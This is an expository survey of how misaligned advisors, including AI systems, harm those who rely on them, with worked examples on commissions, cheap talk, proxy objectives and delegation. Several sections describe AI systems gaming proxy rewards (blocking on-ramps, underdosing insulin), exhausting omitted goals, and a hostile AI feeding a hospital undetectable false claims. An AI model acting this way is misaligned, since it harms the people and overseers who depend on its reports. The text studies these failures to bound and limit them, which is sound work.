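With one seller, the size of the gap depends on what customers believe. Suppose the premium product costs nothing to make, and the seller and the advisor can share their profits through a fixed payment. At any given price, their joint profit is highest when the commission equals the price, because the advisor then considers the full profit from a sale. Wary customers can therefore infer a secret commission from a high price, and they pay less for biased advice. The seller does best by selling the product at cost and paying no commission. The advisor then charges customers a fee for unbiased advice, and the seller collects its profit from the advisor through the fixed payment.

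Naive customers believe that the advice is unbiased whatever the price. The seller therefore does best by having the advisor give free advice and charging a high price for the premium product. Suppose the right product is worth £800 more to a customer than the wrong one, ρ is also £800 and q is uniform. A wary customer pays £200 for advice worth £200 to her. A naive customer pays no fee, but the premium product costs £400. She expects to buy it half of the time, and so to pay £200 on average for the same benefit. But the £400 commission lowers the advisor's cutoff to 25%, so she buys it 75% of the time and pays £300 on average for advice worth only £150 to her. She would have been £150 better off buying the basic product without advice.

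If the seller has to make everyone the same offer, a large enough share of wary customers protects the naive ones. Competition also reduces the exploitation, but firms still earn more when customers are naive, so they have little reason to educate their customers. Banning commissions restores unbiased advice in this model, and so does disclosure if it makes naive customers wary. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 European buyers of financial products, more than half of whom thought advisors or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice.

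Wary customers can also get biased advice if the advisor has no money to pay the seller in advance. The seller can then profit only through a high price, which makes a secret commission worthwhile. Customers foresee this and pay less. Mandatory disclosure would benefit the seller in this case, because the seller could charge more by proving that it pays no commission.

### When a commission improves advice

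Banning commissions can backfire if the advisor has to work to find out what suits the customer. Suppose a specialised product suits only 10% of customers. An unbiased advisor would rarely end up recommending it, so he has little reason to investigate. A commission lowers his cutoff, the probability of a good fit above which he recommends the product, towards 10%. What he learns is then more likely to change his recommendation. His incentive to investigate is strongest when the cutoff reaches 10%, and it weakens if the commission rises further.

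Raising the commission slightly above zero does almost no harm through bad recommendations, but it improves the advisor's information. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that the best commission is therefore above zero when customers are wary.

### Finding customers and advising them

Sales staff often have to find customers as well as advise them. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) studies a firm that faces penalties for unsuitable sales but can't observe how hard its salesperson searches. He earns a salary w, plus a commission b if he makes a sale, but he forfeits both if the customer has a valid complaint.

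Suppose half of all unsuitable sales lead to such a complaint. If the firm wants the advisor to sell only when the product is at least 60% likely to be suitable, a sale at that cutoff has a 20% risk of a complaint. He is indifferent there if 0.8(w + b) = w, so a £100 commission requires a £400 salary. For a cutoff of 80%, the same commission requires a £900 salary. The commission must be high enough to make him search, and the salary must rise with it to keep him from selling below the cutoff. A high cutoff is expensive for the firm because he can collect the salary without searching.

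The firm therefore tolerates more unsuitable sales than an owner selling in person would. Its standard falls when customers become harder to find, so stronger competition can make advice worse. The standard rises with better monitoring, higher penalties or public disclosure of the salesperson's pay. It also rises if one employee finds the customers and another advises them, because the adviser's pay then doesn't have to reward finding customers. *Misselling (financial) products* finds that a firm that can pay only commissions can enforce a standard only up to a limit, and that below this limit a higher standard requires a higher commission.

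## What worst-case bounds guarantee without solving the game

The losses in solved models depend on details that a learner rarely knows, such as how likely each state is and how the advisor's bias varies across states. Some guarantees need only a limit on how far the advisor's payoffs can differ from the learner's. If the difference is never more than ε, the learner loses at most 2ε when the advisor makes the decision or commits to evidence in advance. No such guarantee exists for cheap talk, and the learner's loss can be unlimited if the advisor ignores something she values.

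### Why a small gap limits the loss

Suppose the two payoff functions are on a common scale, such as pounds, and never differ by more than ε in any state or for any action. In a given state, let a* be the learner's best action and a′ the advisor's. He likes a′ at least as much as a*, so

her payoff from a′ ≥ his payoff from a′ − ε ≥ his payoff from a* − ε ≥ her payoff from a* − 2ε.

She therefore loses at most 2ε in every state, and so at most 2ε on average, whatever the probabilities of the states. Without further assumptions, the bound can't be any lower. Suppose ε is £10 and two funds are worth £100 and £81 to a saver. If her advisor values them at £90 and £91, he will pick the second fund and she will lose £19.

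The proof for committed evidence uses expected payoffs. The advisor can reveal everything. If he did, the learner would take her best action in every state, and his expected payoff would be at most ε below hers. He chooses other evidence only if it gives him at least as much, and her expected payoff from that evidence is at most ε below his. So her expected payoff is again at most 2ε below what full knowledge would give her.

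This proof fails for cheap talk because the advisor can't choose full revelation. He can tell the truth, but the learner may not believe him. Even if ε is zero, babbling is an equilibrium, and it costs her 1/12 in the standard example. A small distance between ideal actions doesn't guarantee a small loss in the best equilibrium either, as Dilmé's kinked payoffs show. (With several advisors, a learner can sometimes get a guarantee if a weighted average of their payoff functions is close to hers, even if no single one is.)

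### How loose the bound can be

In the standard example with actions between 0 and 1, ε equals the bias b once the advisor's payoff includes the most favourable term that depends only on the state. The bound on the learner's loss is then 2b, but she loses at most b² if she lets the advisor decide. With a bias of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 and the loss from delegating is at most 0.01. With a bias of 0.01, the bound is 200 times b². Once b exceeds 1/24, or about 0.042, the bound is above 1/12, which is what the learner would lose without advice. Delegating is still worthwhile for biases up to 0.289, but the bound can't show this above 1/24.

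The bound is loose because ε counts disagreements about actions that neither party would choose. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that requires the payoffs to be close only for the two options being compared. In the standard example, these are the learner's ideal action x and the advisor's ideal action x + b. At x, she loses nothing and he loses b². At x + b, she loses b² and he loses nothing. Their payoffs differ by b² in both cases, so the bound falls to 2b², only twice the true loss. But to use this version, the learner has to know which action the advisor would choose.

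### When the advisor ignores something the learner values

Suppose a client has £100 to divide between two goods, and her payoff is log x + log y, where x and y are the amounts spent on each. She does best to spend £50 on each. An advisor whose payoff is log x alone spends as much as he can on the first good. If he leaves £1 for the second, she loses 3.2 compared with the even split. If he leaves a penny, she loses 7.8, and her loss grows without bound as y approaches zero. Leaving a penny instead of £1 raises his payoff by only 0.01 but lowers hers by 4.6. The 2ε bound does not limit her loss here because the payoffs differ by log y, which can be arbitrarily large in magnitude.

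Even slight concern for the second good would limit her loss. If his payoff is log x + w log y, he spends a share w/(1 + w) of the budget on it, and she loses

log[(1 + w)² / (4w)].

This is 0.12 when w is ½, 1.1 when w is 0.1 and 3.2 when w is 0.01.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete objective has such extreme effects. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only some of them. The person's payoff, the system's objective and the use of resources all increase continuously with the attributes they depend on, and each attribute has a minimum. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits ends up at its minimum.

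They prove that her payoff eventually falls below any level u, however low, under two conditions:

- For every payoff level, the feasible states that give her at least that payoff form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad for her.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. How low it must be depends on u and on the system's objective.

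The budget example meets both conditions if the attributes are log x and log y, which have no minimum. It would fail the first condition if the client's payoff were x + y and she could go into debt on either good, because moving any amount of money from one to the other would not hurt her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness is also necessary for the result to hold for every incomplete objective.

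Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her payoff is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Her best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. She then loses about 5.9, but she could lose more if the attributes could fall below zero.

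The loss can be unlimited here because the advisor can use up the attributes his objective omits, whereas in the linear pay model he only neglects them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider a system that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Under this constraint, and with a suitable objective, any gain for the system is an equal gain for the person. The constraint is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

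Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. Suppose the client's £100 starts out split into £80 for x and £20 for y. An extra pound is worth more to her when spent on y, so she tells the advisor to increase y and stops him when the split is even. This works if he takes money from x only to spend it on y, and moves slowly enough for her to react. If he might waste any amount of money for a tiny gain in y, the policy with the best worst case is to switch him off immediately.

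An objective that leaves nothing out can still fail if it also rewards a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an AI system earns a large reward M for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Its objective is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each period spent at a stepping stone towards the goal. Suppose M is 100, a success takes 1,000 periods, and the stepping stone has no value in itself. Pursuing the final goal then earns about 0.1 per period, while staying at the stepping stone scores 5, so the system stays there and never reaches the goal. The learner loses 0.1 per period, which is far below the 2ε limit of 10 but is everything it could have gained.

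### Comparing the gap with what is at stake

To avoid this problem, Skalse and colleagues measure the gap relative to what the learner could gain or lose. They compare reward functions, which assign a payoff to each step an AI system takes from one state to another. Their STARC metrics first remove any parts of the rewards that can't affect which behaviour is better, such as a bonus for entering a state when an equivalent penalty for leaving cancels it. They then divide what remains of each function by a measure of its size and take the distance between the results. Neither a flat fee nor multiplying the advisor's payoff by ten changes this distance. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies (complete rules of behaviour) in the same order.

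The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. Let d be the STARC distance between the learner's and the advisor's reward functions, and let R be the difference between her payoffs from the best and worst policies. If the advisor likes one policy at least as much as another, then choosing it instead of the other costs her at most

U × R × d,

where U is a constant. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues apply the 2ε argument to the standardised functions and then convert the result back to her original scale. They also prove that there is always some pair of policies for which the advisor's preference costs her at least L × R × d, where L is a positive constant. Both constants depend on the environment and the metric, but not on the two reward functions. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

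An advisor with a free choice may cause the learner a smaller loss than the worst-case lower bound. Suppose three funds are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a saver. One advisor values them at 1, 2 and 0, and another values them at 2, 0 and 1. Once the average is subtracted from each list, both advisors' lists are 60 degrees from the saver's, so their goals are equally far from hers by this measure. The first advisor picks her second-best fund, so she loses half of the range, while the second picks her favourite. But if her favourite closes to new investors, the second advisor picks the fund she likes least. STARC accounts for such changes by covering every pair of options.

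In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The distance correlated at up to 0.87 with the loss from pursuing the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for the standard version of an earlier measure called EPIC. Measuring the distance is harder in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two functions that rank all behaviour identically, and 1.71 between two exact opposites. The estimates put the functions in the right order but would be poor inputs to a numerical guarantee.

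### Goals that agree under ordinary behaviour

A single limit on the gap is of little use if the goals agree in ordinary situations but differ enormously in rare ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an AI system that controls a few self-driving cars in traffic. Its designer wants short commutes but rewards it for a high average speed. The two go together when people drive normally. But the system learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

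They therefore compare the goals only under existing behaviour, called the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the learner's and the advisor's payoffs over the states and actions that the base policy produces, and assume it is positive. Suppose new behaviour raises the advisor's average payoff by P, and let G be the learner's gain. Each is in standard deviations of that party's own payoff under the base policy. Let D measure how much behaviour changes. It is the average, under the new behaviour, of the ratio of each state-action pair's new frequency to its old one, minus 1. Then

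G ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)D)] / r.

The proof splits the advisor's payoff into r times the learner's payoff and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing behaviour by D can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)D), so any further gain for the advisor must come from a gain for the learner. The proof applies only if the new behaviour never includes anything the base policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about those cases.

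Suppose a saver picks funds at random from a large pool. Across the pool, her payoff from a fund has a correlation of 0.8 with her advisor's, and his payoffs are normally distributed. He offers to pick for her instead, choosing at random from the funds he likes best.

| Funds he picks from | D | His gain P | Her guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top quarter | 3 | 1.27 | 0.29 |
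| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −4.1 |

She is sure to gain on average if he picks from his top quarter, but the correlation guarantees very little if he picks only from his top 1%, because those funds could all be bad for her without much affecting the correlation across the whole pool. Following his advice moderately is therefore safer than following it to the extreme.

This guarantee compares the learner's payoff with what she already gets under the base policy, not with what she would get with full knowledge. If the base policy is known to be nearly optimal, the guarantee also limits her loss as this literature usually defines it. But for any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some new behaviour would benefit both parties, yet the formula never guarantees her a gain.

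They also trained AI systems with a penalty for changing D. In the traffic simulation, the designer's true score was −2,280 under the base policy and −57,380 when the system pursued speed without the penalty. With the penalty it was −1,150, close to the −930 of a system trained on the true goal. The −1,150 score comes from the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who couldn't measure the true score might not find.

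The penalty has to apply to the situations the behaviour leads to as well as each action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system that also aimed to save money gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on changes in individual actions can guarantee the learner's payoff in general.

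### Choosing from a list

When an advisor has to choose one of several separate options, researchers often state guarantees as a share of some benchmark. A guarantee of half the benchmark is strong if the benchmark is full knowledge, but weaker if it is only the best available rule. (The limit of 3/2 that Yachbes and Tardos proved is different again, since it caps what a learner can gain over having no advice.)

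In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018), an advisor examines n options, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The learner knows the distribution and can check what the proposed option is worth to her before accepting it. If she announces a suitable minimum value θ and rejects anything below it, her expected value is at least half of what it would be if she examined all n options herself, however misaligned the advisor is.

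To see why, choose θ so that the best option exceeds it with probability ½. Half of the time, the advisor has an acceptable option to propose, which gives the learner at least θ/2 on average. If only one option qualifies, he has to propose it, so she also gets the amount by which it exceeds θ. For any given option, the others all fall short with probability at least ½, so this adds, on average, at least half of the total amount by which options exceed θ. The best option is worth at most θ plus that total, so she gets at least half of its expected value. This assumes that payoffs are never negative and that the advisor would rather have a proposal accepted than not.

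The learner can often do better than half. Suppose a letting agent views ten flats for a tenant, and each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she viewed them all herself, she would expect to get 0.91. If she accepts only flats worth at least 0.8, at least one qualifies with probability 0.89, so she gets at least 0.71 on average. If she set no minimum, an agent with opposite preferences would choose the worst flat, which is worth 0.09 on average.

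If the two parties' values for an option are independent and continuously distributed, the guarantee rises from a half to about 63%. It rises to 74.5% if she can also see what the proposal is worth to him, because she can then demand more from options that benefit him a lot. For the basic guarantee, she needs to know how many options he examined, but not what the proposal is worth to him.

The guarantee disappears if she can't check an option's value and can only decide which options to allow. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) gives an example with n options, each worth almost 1 to the learner with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. The advisor also has a fixed bias towards each option, and these biases differ so much that he always picks the allowed option he is most biased towards. With 100 options, full knowledge would give her about 0.63 on average,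 but she gets only 0.01 whatever she allows. If she could check the proposed option and reject it if it was worthless, she would get the same 0.63 as with full knowledge.

If the options' values are independent, the learner can exclude every option for which the advisor's bias is above a well-chosen level and still get at least a third of what the best possible list of allowed options would give her. For example, a firm might let an engineer choose a machine that he doesn't have to pay for. His bias towards each machine is its price, so the rule amounts to a budget.

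If the advisor also has an outside option of random value that the learner can't forbid, such rules can't in general guarantee a constant share. If values are correlated, the guarantee weakens as the least likely combination of values becomes rarer. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) shows that when values are independent, an algorithm can find a list as close to the best one as desired in a manageable time, even with a random outside option. Without an outside option, the 10% of cases that are worst for the advisor provide at most 20% of the learner's expected payoff under the best list. That list can still give her far less than full knowledge would.

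*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an advisor who can lie about an option's value and a learner who has to pay to inspect it. If consulting him is free, she can get at least a third of what the best rule would give her against the least helpful advisor. She does this by using the better of two simple rules: taking the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything, or asking for a proposal, inspecting it, and accepting it only if it is good enough.

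The learner may need either rule. If only one of many similar options is valuable, the advisor can point her to it, while searching for it herself would be expensive. If inspecting the options costs more than they are worth, she should choose without inspecting. The guarantee rises to a half if all options cost the same to inspect. If the advisor charges a fee, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove a constant share only for some classes of problems.

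### Delegating every decision or only some

The guarantees so far concern a given decision problem. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a learner should be willing to let an advisor, such as an AI system, make every decision she might face. They compare delegating with what she would expect if she decided alone. Even against this low benchmark, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what he believes and wants, he must have the same preference.

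The proof uses a decision that exposes a disagreement. If the advisor and learner would rank two actions differently under some combination of beliefs and goals, the learner could face a choice whose options differ only when the advisor has that combination. Delegating would hurt her in that case and make no difference otherwise. For example, an advisor with a bias of 0.05 might have to choose between a fund that automatically invests the right share of a saver's money in stocks and one that invests five percentage points more. He would pick the second, while the saver would pick the first without needing advice.

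The theorem assumes that the advisor knows his own beliefs and goals and might break ties either way. It also assumes that the possible decisions include every way of combining two actions across different states. This last assumption is strong, since few advisors will face most of those decisions.

For one class of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues compare the average loss from the advisor's mistakes with the average loss from the learner's own. Suppose the learner is offered investments whose profit is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The advisor knows the profit and earns a commission of 0.5 whenever she invests, so he accepts any investment that loses her less than 0.5. On her own, her expected profit is zero. If she delegates, it is about 0.19 per investment, three-quarters of the 0.25 she would get with full knowledge. His commission is as large as the average profit or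 loss, but he still rejects the investments that would lose her the most. If every investment instead loses between 0 and 0.5, with all losses in that range equally likely, he accepts them all and she loses 0.25 on average, when she could have lost nothing by refusing them herself.

An advisor may also have access to better opportunities. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain payoffs, while Bob, who shares her beliefs and goals, can open those three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, she expects 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 if he decides. She would still benefit from delegating if he charged her 1 per box, although the fee would put their interests in conflict. Greater access can also hurt her, because the advisor's extra options may include worse ones.

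## What models say when the learner does not know the gap

A learner who doesn't know how far her advisor's goal is from hers can do better or worse than one who does. In the standard example with a small bias, a learner who believes everything the advisor says loses much less than one who knows the bias and discounts for it. But a credulous learner loses a lot when other learners discount the same advice, or when the advisor's goal doesn't depend on the state. A learner who is merely unsure of the bias may also lose less than one who knows it.

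### Taking advice at face value

If the advisor knows that the saver believes whatever he says, he adds his bias b to the right share, and she invests exactly what he wants. His exaggeration doesn't escalate as it does in cheap talk, because she doesn't correct for it.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, point out that full credulity is equivalent to delegation with a cap at the top of the scale. In states above 1 − b, the advisor can only say 1. The learner's loss is therefore

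b² − 2b³/3,

slightly less than the b² she would lose under full delegation. With a bias of 0.05 it is 0.0024, compared with 0.0159 for a sophisticated learner in the best cheap talk equilibrium. Credulity remains better than sophistication until the bias reaches about 0.33, where the learner would do better to ignore the advisor.

The learner can safely believe the advisor here because he wants her action to follow the state. An advisor who cared only about earning a commission on every pound invested would always tell her to invest everything. If she believed him, her expected loss would be ⅓, four times what she would lose with no advice.

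### When only some learners are credulous

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an analyst whose forecast reaches many investors. A share α of them take the forecast literally, and the rest know the analyst's strategy and work out the truth. The analyst wants the investors' average response to be too high by b. He achieves this if he overstates by b/α, because the credulous investors then overshoot by b/α and the others not at all.

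The advisor overstates by the same amount if he faces a single learner who is credulous with probability α. At that level of overstatement, a sophisticated learner's action is below the advisor's ideal and a credulous learner's is above it. If he exaggerated slightly more, his expected gain with a sophisticated learner would equal his expected loss with a credulous one. He overstates even if the learner is sophisticated, as long as he thinks the learner might be credulous.

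A credulous learner loses b²/α², so her loss grows as credulous learners become rarer. If the bias b is 0.05 and the credulous share α is one in four, the analyst overstates by 20 percentage points. Each credulous investor then loses 0.04, 16 times what she would lose if everyone were credulous. The average loss across all investors is b²/α, which also rises as α falls.

These formulas assume that the scale has no upper limit. Between 0 and 1, the advisor runs out of room to exaggerate, so he lumps the highest states together. Ottaviani and Squintani's equations give the following losses for a bias of 0.05:

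| Share of credulous learners | Usual overstatement | Credulous learner's loss | Sophisticated learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.0024 | – |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.0094 | 0.0001 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.0347 | 0.0007 |
| 0% | – | – | 0.0159 |

Sophisticated learners benefit from the credulous ones, whose overshooting restrains the advisor much as reporting costs do in Bertomeu's model.

This means that educating learners can leave them worse off as a group. When half of all learners are credulous, one who learns to discount the advice cuts her own loss from 0.0094 to 0.0001 but slightly raises everyone else's. If everyone learned to discount it, each would lose over six times as much as if everyone were credulous. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore prefer policies that reduce the advisor's bias to policies that educate learners.

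Kartik and colleagues similarly argue for requiring banks to separate research from investment banking. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would want to separate them anyway, because bias would only make its advice less informative. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them, so it may not separate the two unless it has to.

If few learners are credulous, the intervals of ordinary cheap talk can also occur in equilibrium. The advisor then names the average state in each interval, and this deceives nobody. But Ottaviani and Squintani find the beliefs behind this equilibrium somewhat implausible, because a sophisticated learner who hears a slightly lower number than she expected would have to conclude that the state is higher.

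### An advisor who may or may not be biased

A learner may know that her advisor might be biased but be unable to tell whether he is. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) shows that any such doubt prevents the advisor from fully revealing what he knows. An analyst who shares investors' goals can sometimes credibly report bad news, but never good news.

Suppose a saver's advisor is equally likely to share her goal or to want her to invest as much as possible. If the right share to invest is below about 59%, an aligned advisor can tell her the exact figure, and she will believe him because a biased advisor would never name one so low. If the right share is higher, the aligned advisor can only say "buy", which a biased advisor always says. When she hears "buy", she invests 59%, the average right share across all the cases in which she would hear it, even if her advisor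 is honest and the right share is 95%. Her average loss is 0.057, compared with 0.083 without advice.

If only one advisor in ten were aligned, she would invest 51% after hearing "buy", but she would still take low figures literally. In Blanes i Vidal's (2003) model of securities analysts, investors also react more to bad news than to good, and the difference is larger when they are more suspicious.

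### Why forced disclosure can hurt

In the saver's case, making the advisor disclose his motives would reduce her average loss from 0.057 to 0.042, because an aligned advisor could then tell her everything, even though a biased one would be useless. But Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many cases in which both parties do better without disclosure, because hiding the bias lets the more biased type of advisor communicate more precisely.

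For example, suppose the bias in the standard example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. If the learner knows the bias, an advisor with either bias can tell her only whether the state is "low" or "high". An advisor with bias 0.1 says "low" in states below 0.3, and one with bias 0.2 says "low" in states below 0.1. Her average loss is 0.0458.

If she doesn't know the bias, the cuts move to about 0.25 and 0.15, and her loss falls to 0.0439. "Low" now often comes from the less biased advisor, who uses it in higher states. She therefore responds with 0.11, instead of the 0.05 she would choose if she knew the advisor was the more biased one. This higher response makes the more biased advisor more willing to admit that the state is low. The less biased advisor's messages become less useful, but by a smaller amount. The advisor also does better on average.

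The benefit can be larger if the learner doesn't know the direction of the bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. If she knew which, she could learn nothing from talk and would lose 0.083. When she doesn't know, the advisor can say "low" or "high", and she responds with 0.34 or 0.66. An advisor with the upward bias says "low" in states below 0.2, because his ideal action in those states is closer to 0.34. Her loss falls to 0.058. Li shows in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* that disclosure never benefits either party when the direction of the bias is unknown.

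Disclosing the advisor's bias can also hurt the learner when the advisor's evidence is verifiable, according to *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022). In this model, the advisor may stay silent because he knows nothing or because he is hiding what he knows. A learner who knows that he wants a higher action suspects that his silence hides a low state, so she chooses a low action. If he knows nothing, this is a mistake, and it would have been smaller if she hadn't known his bias. Mandatory disclosure therefore hurts her when the bias is small.

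A lone advisor is unlikely to disclose his bias voluntarily. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, consider an advisor who can announce whether his bias is high or low before he learns the state. The high-bias advisor would claim a low bias unless the learner rewarded his honesty with a more detailed exchange afterwards. But any reward large enough to make him honest would also tempt the low-bias advisor to claim a high bias. They find that no equilibrium with informative talk reveals the bias.

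### Small disagreements about the bias

In the examples so far, the learner is unsure of the bias, but both parties agree on how likely each possible bias is. *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) drops the assumption that they agree. Both parties know that the bias is at most some small amount ε in either direction, but each may be wrong about what the other believes.

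Suppose ε is one percentage point. The advisor can then exaggerate by one more point each round, and the learner can subtract one more point in response, as happens when exact honesty unravels in cheap talk. But the two may expect different numbers of rounds. The exaggeration and the correction cancel out if each party correctly predicts the other's adjustment. But if the learner subtracts 30 points when the advisor has added none, her action is 30 points too low.

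Miura and Yamashita prove that on a scale without limits, there are beliefs of this kind under which any action can occur in any state, however small ε is. This requires learners to interpret the same message differently and advisors to expect different reactions to it. If either kind of disagreement is missing, the errors stay within bounds.

A similar result holds when everyone's beliefs come from one shared set of probabilities. The advisor thinks there is a tiny chance α that the learner will take him literally, so he overstates by b/α, as he does with credulous learners. The rare learner who takes him literally makes a huge error, which adds about b²/α to the average loss. In this example, α shrinks much faster than the bias b, so the average loss grows without limit as the bias approaches zero. However, the beliefs were chosen to produce this outcome, and the example also assumes that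 all states on an infinite line are equally likely. It therefore gives little idea of how often small disagreements cause serious harm.

### Building a reputation and protecting it

A learner who consults the same advisor repeatedly can try to judge his motives from his record. Kartik and colleagues describe an early model by Sobel (1985), in which the learner doesn't know whether the advisor's goals are identical to hers or opposed to them. An opposed advisor tells the truth at first to build credibility, then exploits it.

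Suppose a saver asks an advisor about two funds, and sees how the first turned out before she asks about the second. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is on her side. Each fund is equally likely to be good or bad, and she wants to put everything into a good fund and nothing into a bad one. Her loss on each fund is the squared distance between the share she invests and the right share, but the loss on the second fund counts W times as much.

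If an enemy lies about the first fund, the investor loses 1, then ignores him and loses W/4 on average on the second. If he tells the truth about the first fund, she still thinks there is an 80% chance that he is a friend. When he then lies about the second fund, her investment is off by 80 percentage points and she loses 0.64W. He therefore waits until the second fund to lie if W is more than about 2.6.

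She learns nothing from his perfect record, because a friend would have the same one. She is still right to listen to him, because her expected loss on the second fund is 0.16W, compared with 0.25W if she ignored him.

Concern for reputation can make a friend lie too. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris studies an advisor who shares the learner's goals but doesn't want to look biased. Suppose the saver's advisor is equally likely to be a friend or a salesman who recommends every fund because he cares only about today's commission. If friends are honest, a recommendation lowers the chance that he is a friend from ½ to ⅓, while a warning proves that he is one.

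This affects how she responds to his next advice. After one recommendation, she would invest only 60% in the next fund he recommended, whereas after a warning she would invest everything. If she won't find out how the first fund performed before she makes the second decision, a friend might therefore warn her against a good fund. This raises her loss on that fund from 1/9 to 1, so the warning is worthwhile only if the second decision matters more than about 11 times as much as the first. Morris proves that an advisor who cares enough about his reputation conveys no information, even though he and the learner want the same thing.

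A learner may not be able to work out the gap from a long record either. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) find equilibria in which learners still disagree about the state after infinitely many messages. Suppose a friend describes a fund correctly 70% of the time and an enemy only 30% of the time. If 70% of an advisor's reports call the fund good, he could be a friend describing a good fund or an enemy describing a bad one. If good and bad funds are equally common, a saver who began 80% sure that the advisor was a friend ends up 80% sure that the fund is good, while a saver who began 40% sure ends up 40% sure.

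### Limiting what a suspect advisor can influence

The learner can also limit the harm by choosing what to ask. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital whose AI system may be helpful or hostile. The hospital knows a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Its payoff is 1 for each patient it treats correctly, −1 for each it treats wrongly and 0 for each it doesn't treat.

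The hospital can give the AI a patient attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, a hostile AI claims that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other group do. These claims fit the known fact that 40% of patients need treatment, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats the 60% group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6 per patient.

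If the hospital gives the AI no attribute, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. Suppose the AI is hostile with probability h, and the hospital expects the best case from a helpful AI and the worst case from a hostile one. Full trust then has an expected value of 0.4(1 − h) − 0.6h, or 0.4 − h. If the only alternative is to give the AI no attribute, full trust is better only when h is below 0.4.

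A better compromise is an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI could get the other group treated only by claiming that at least half of them need it. Because that group is more than 80% of all patients, the claim would imply that more than 40% of all patients need treatment, and the hospital knows that the share is 40%. The AI can therefore influence the treatment of only the small group, and the hospital gets about 0.2 in the best case and −0.2 in the worst. The hospital should trust the AI fully if h is below ⅓, use the compromise if h is between ⅓ and ½, and give the AI no information if h is above ½.

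If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can't get the larger group treated even if the hospital fully trusts it. The hospital then controls its risk by limiting the size of the group the AI can single out. If it is willing to treat at most 10% of patients wrongly, it should use attributes that single out no more than 10%.

The hospital can do better if it knows limits on what an attribute could reveal. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be helpful or hostile. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the best attribute singles out about 16% of patients. It could show that a patient certainly needs treatment, but never that the chance of needing it is below 16%. A helpful AI raises the hospital's payoff by 0.16, and a hostile one reduces it by only 0.11, because some of the patients treated on its advice need treatment anyway. With such attributes,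 consulting the AI is worthwhile as long as the chance of hostility is below 71%, instead of 50%.

The model assumes that the AI is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. It also requires the hospital to know the true share of patients who need treatment, which the hospital uses to rule out the larger lies.

### Learners who follow the record

Some learners do whatever has worked best so far, without trying to work out the advisor's motives. Many learning algorithms work roughly this way, and an advisor who knows this can steer them.

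Suppose 30% of funds are good, and a saver gains 1 from each good fund she buys and loses 1 from each bad one. She follows her advisor's recommendations as long as they have made her money overall. He wants her to buy as many funds as possible. For the first 500 funds, he recommends only the 150 good ones, and she gains 150. He then recommends everything, so she loses 0.4 per fund on average, and her gains run out after another 375 funds. She has bought 525 of 875 funds, or 60%, and gained nothing. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also gets a 60% conviction rate, by committing to a rule in advance. The advisor doesn't need to commit to a rule because the saver relies on his record instead.

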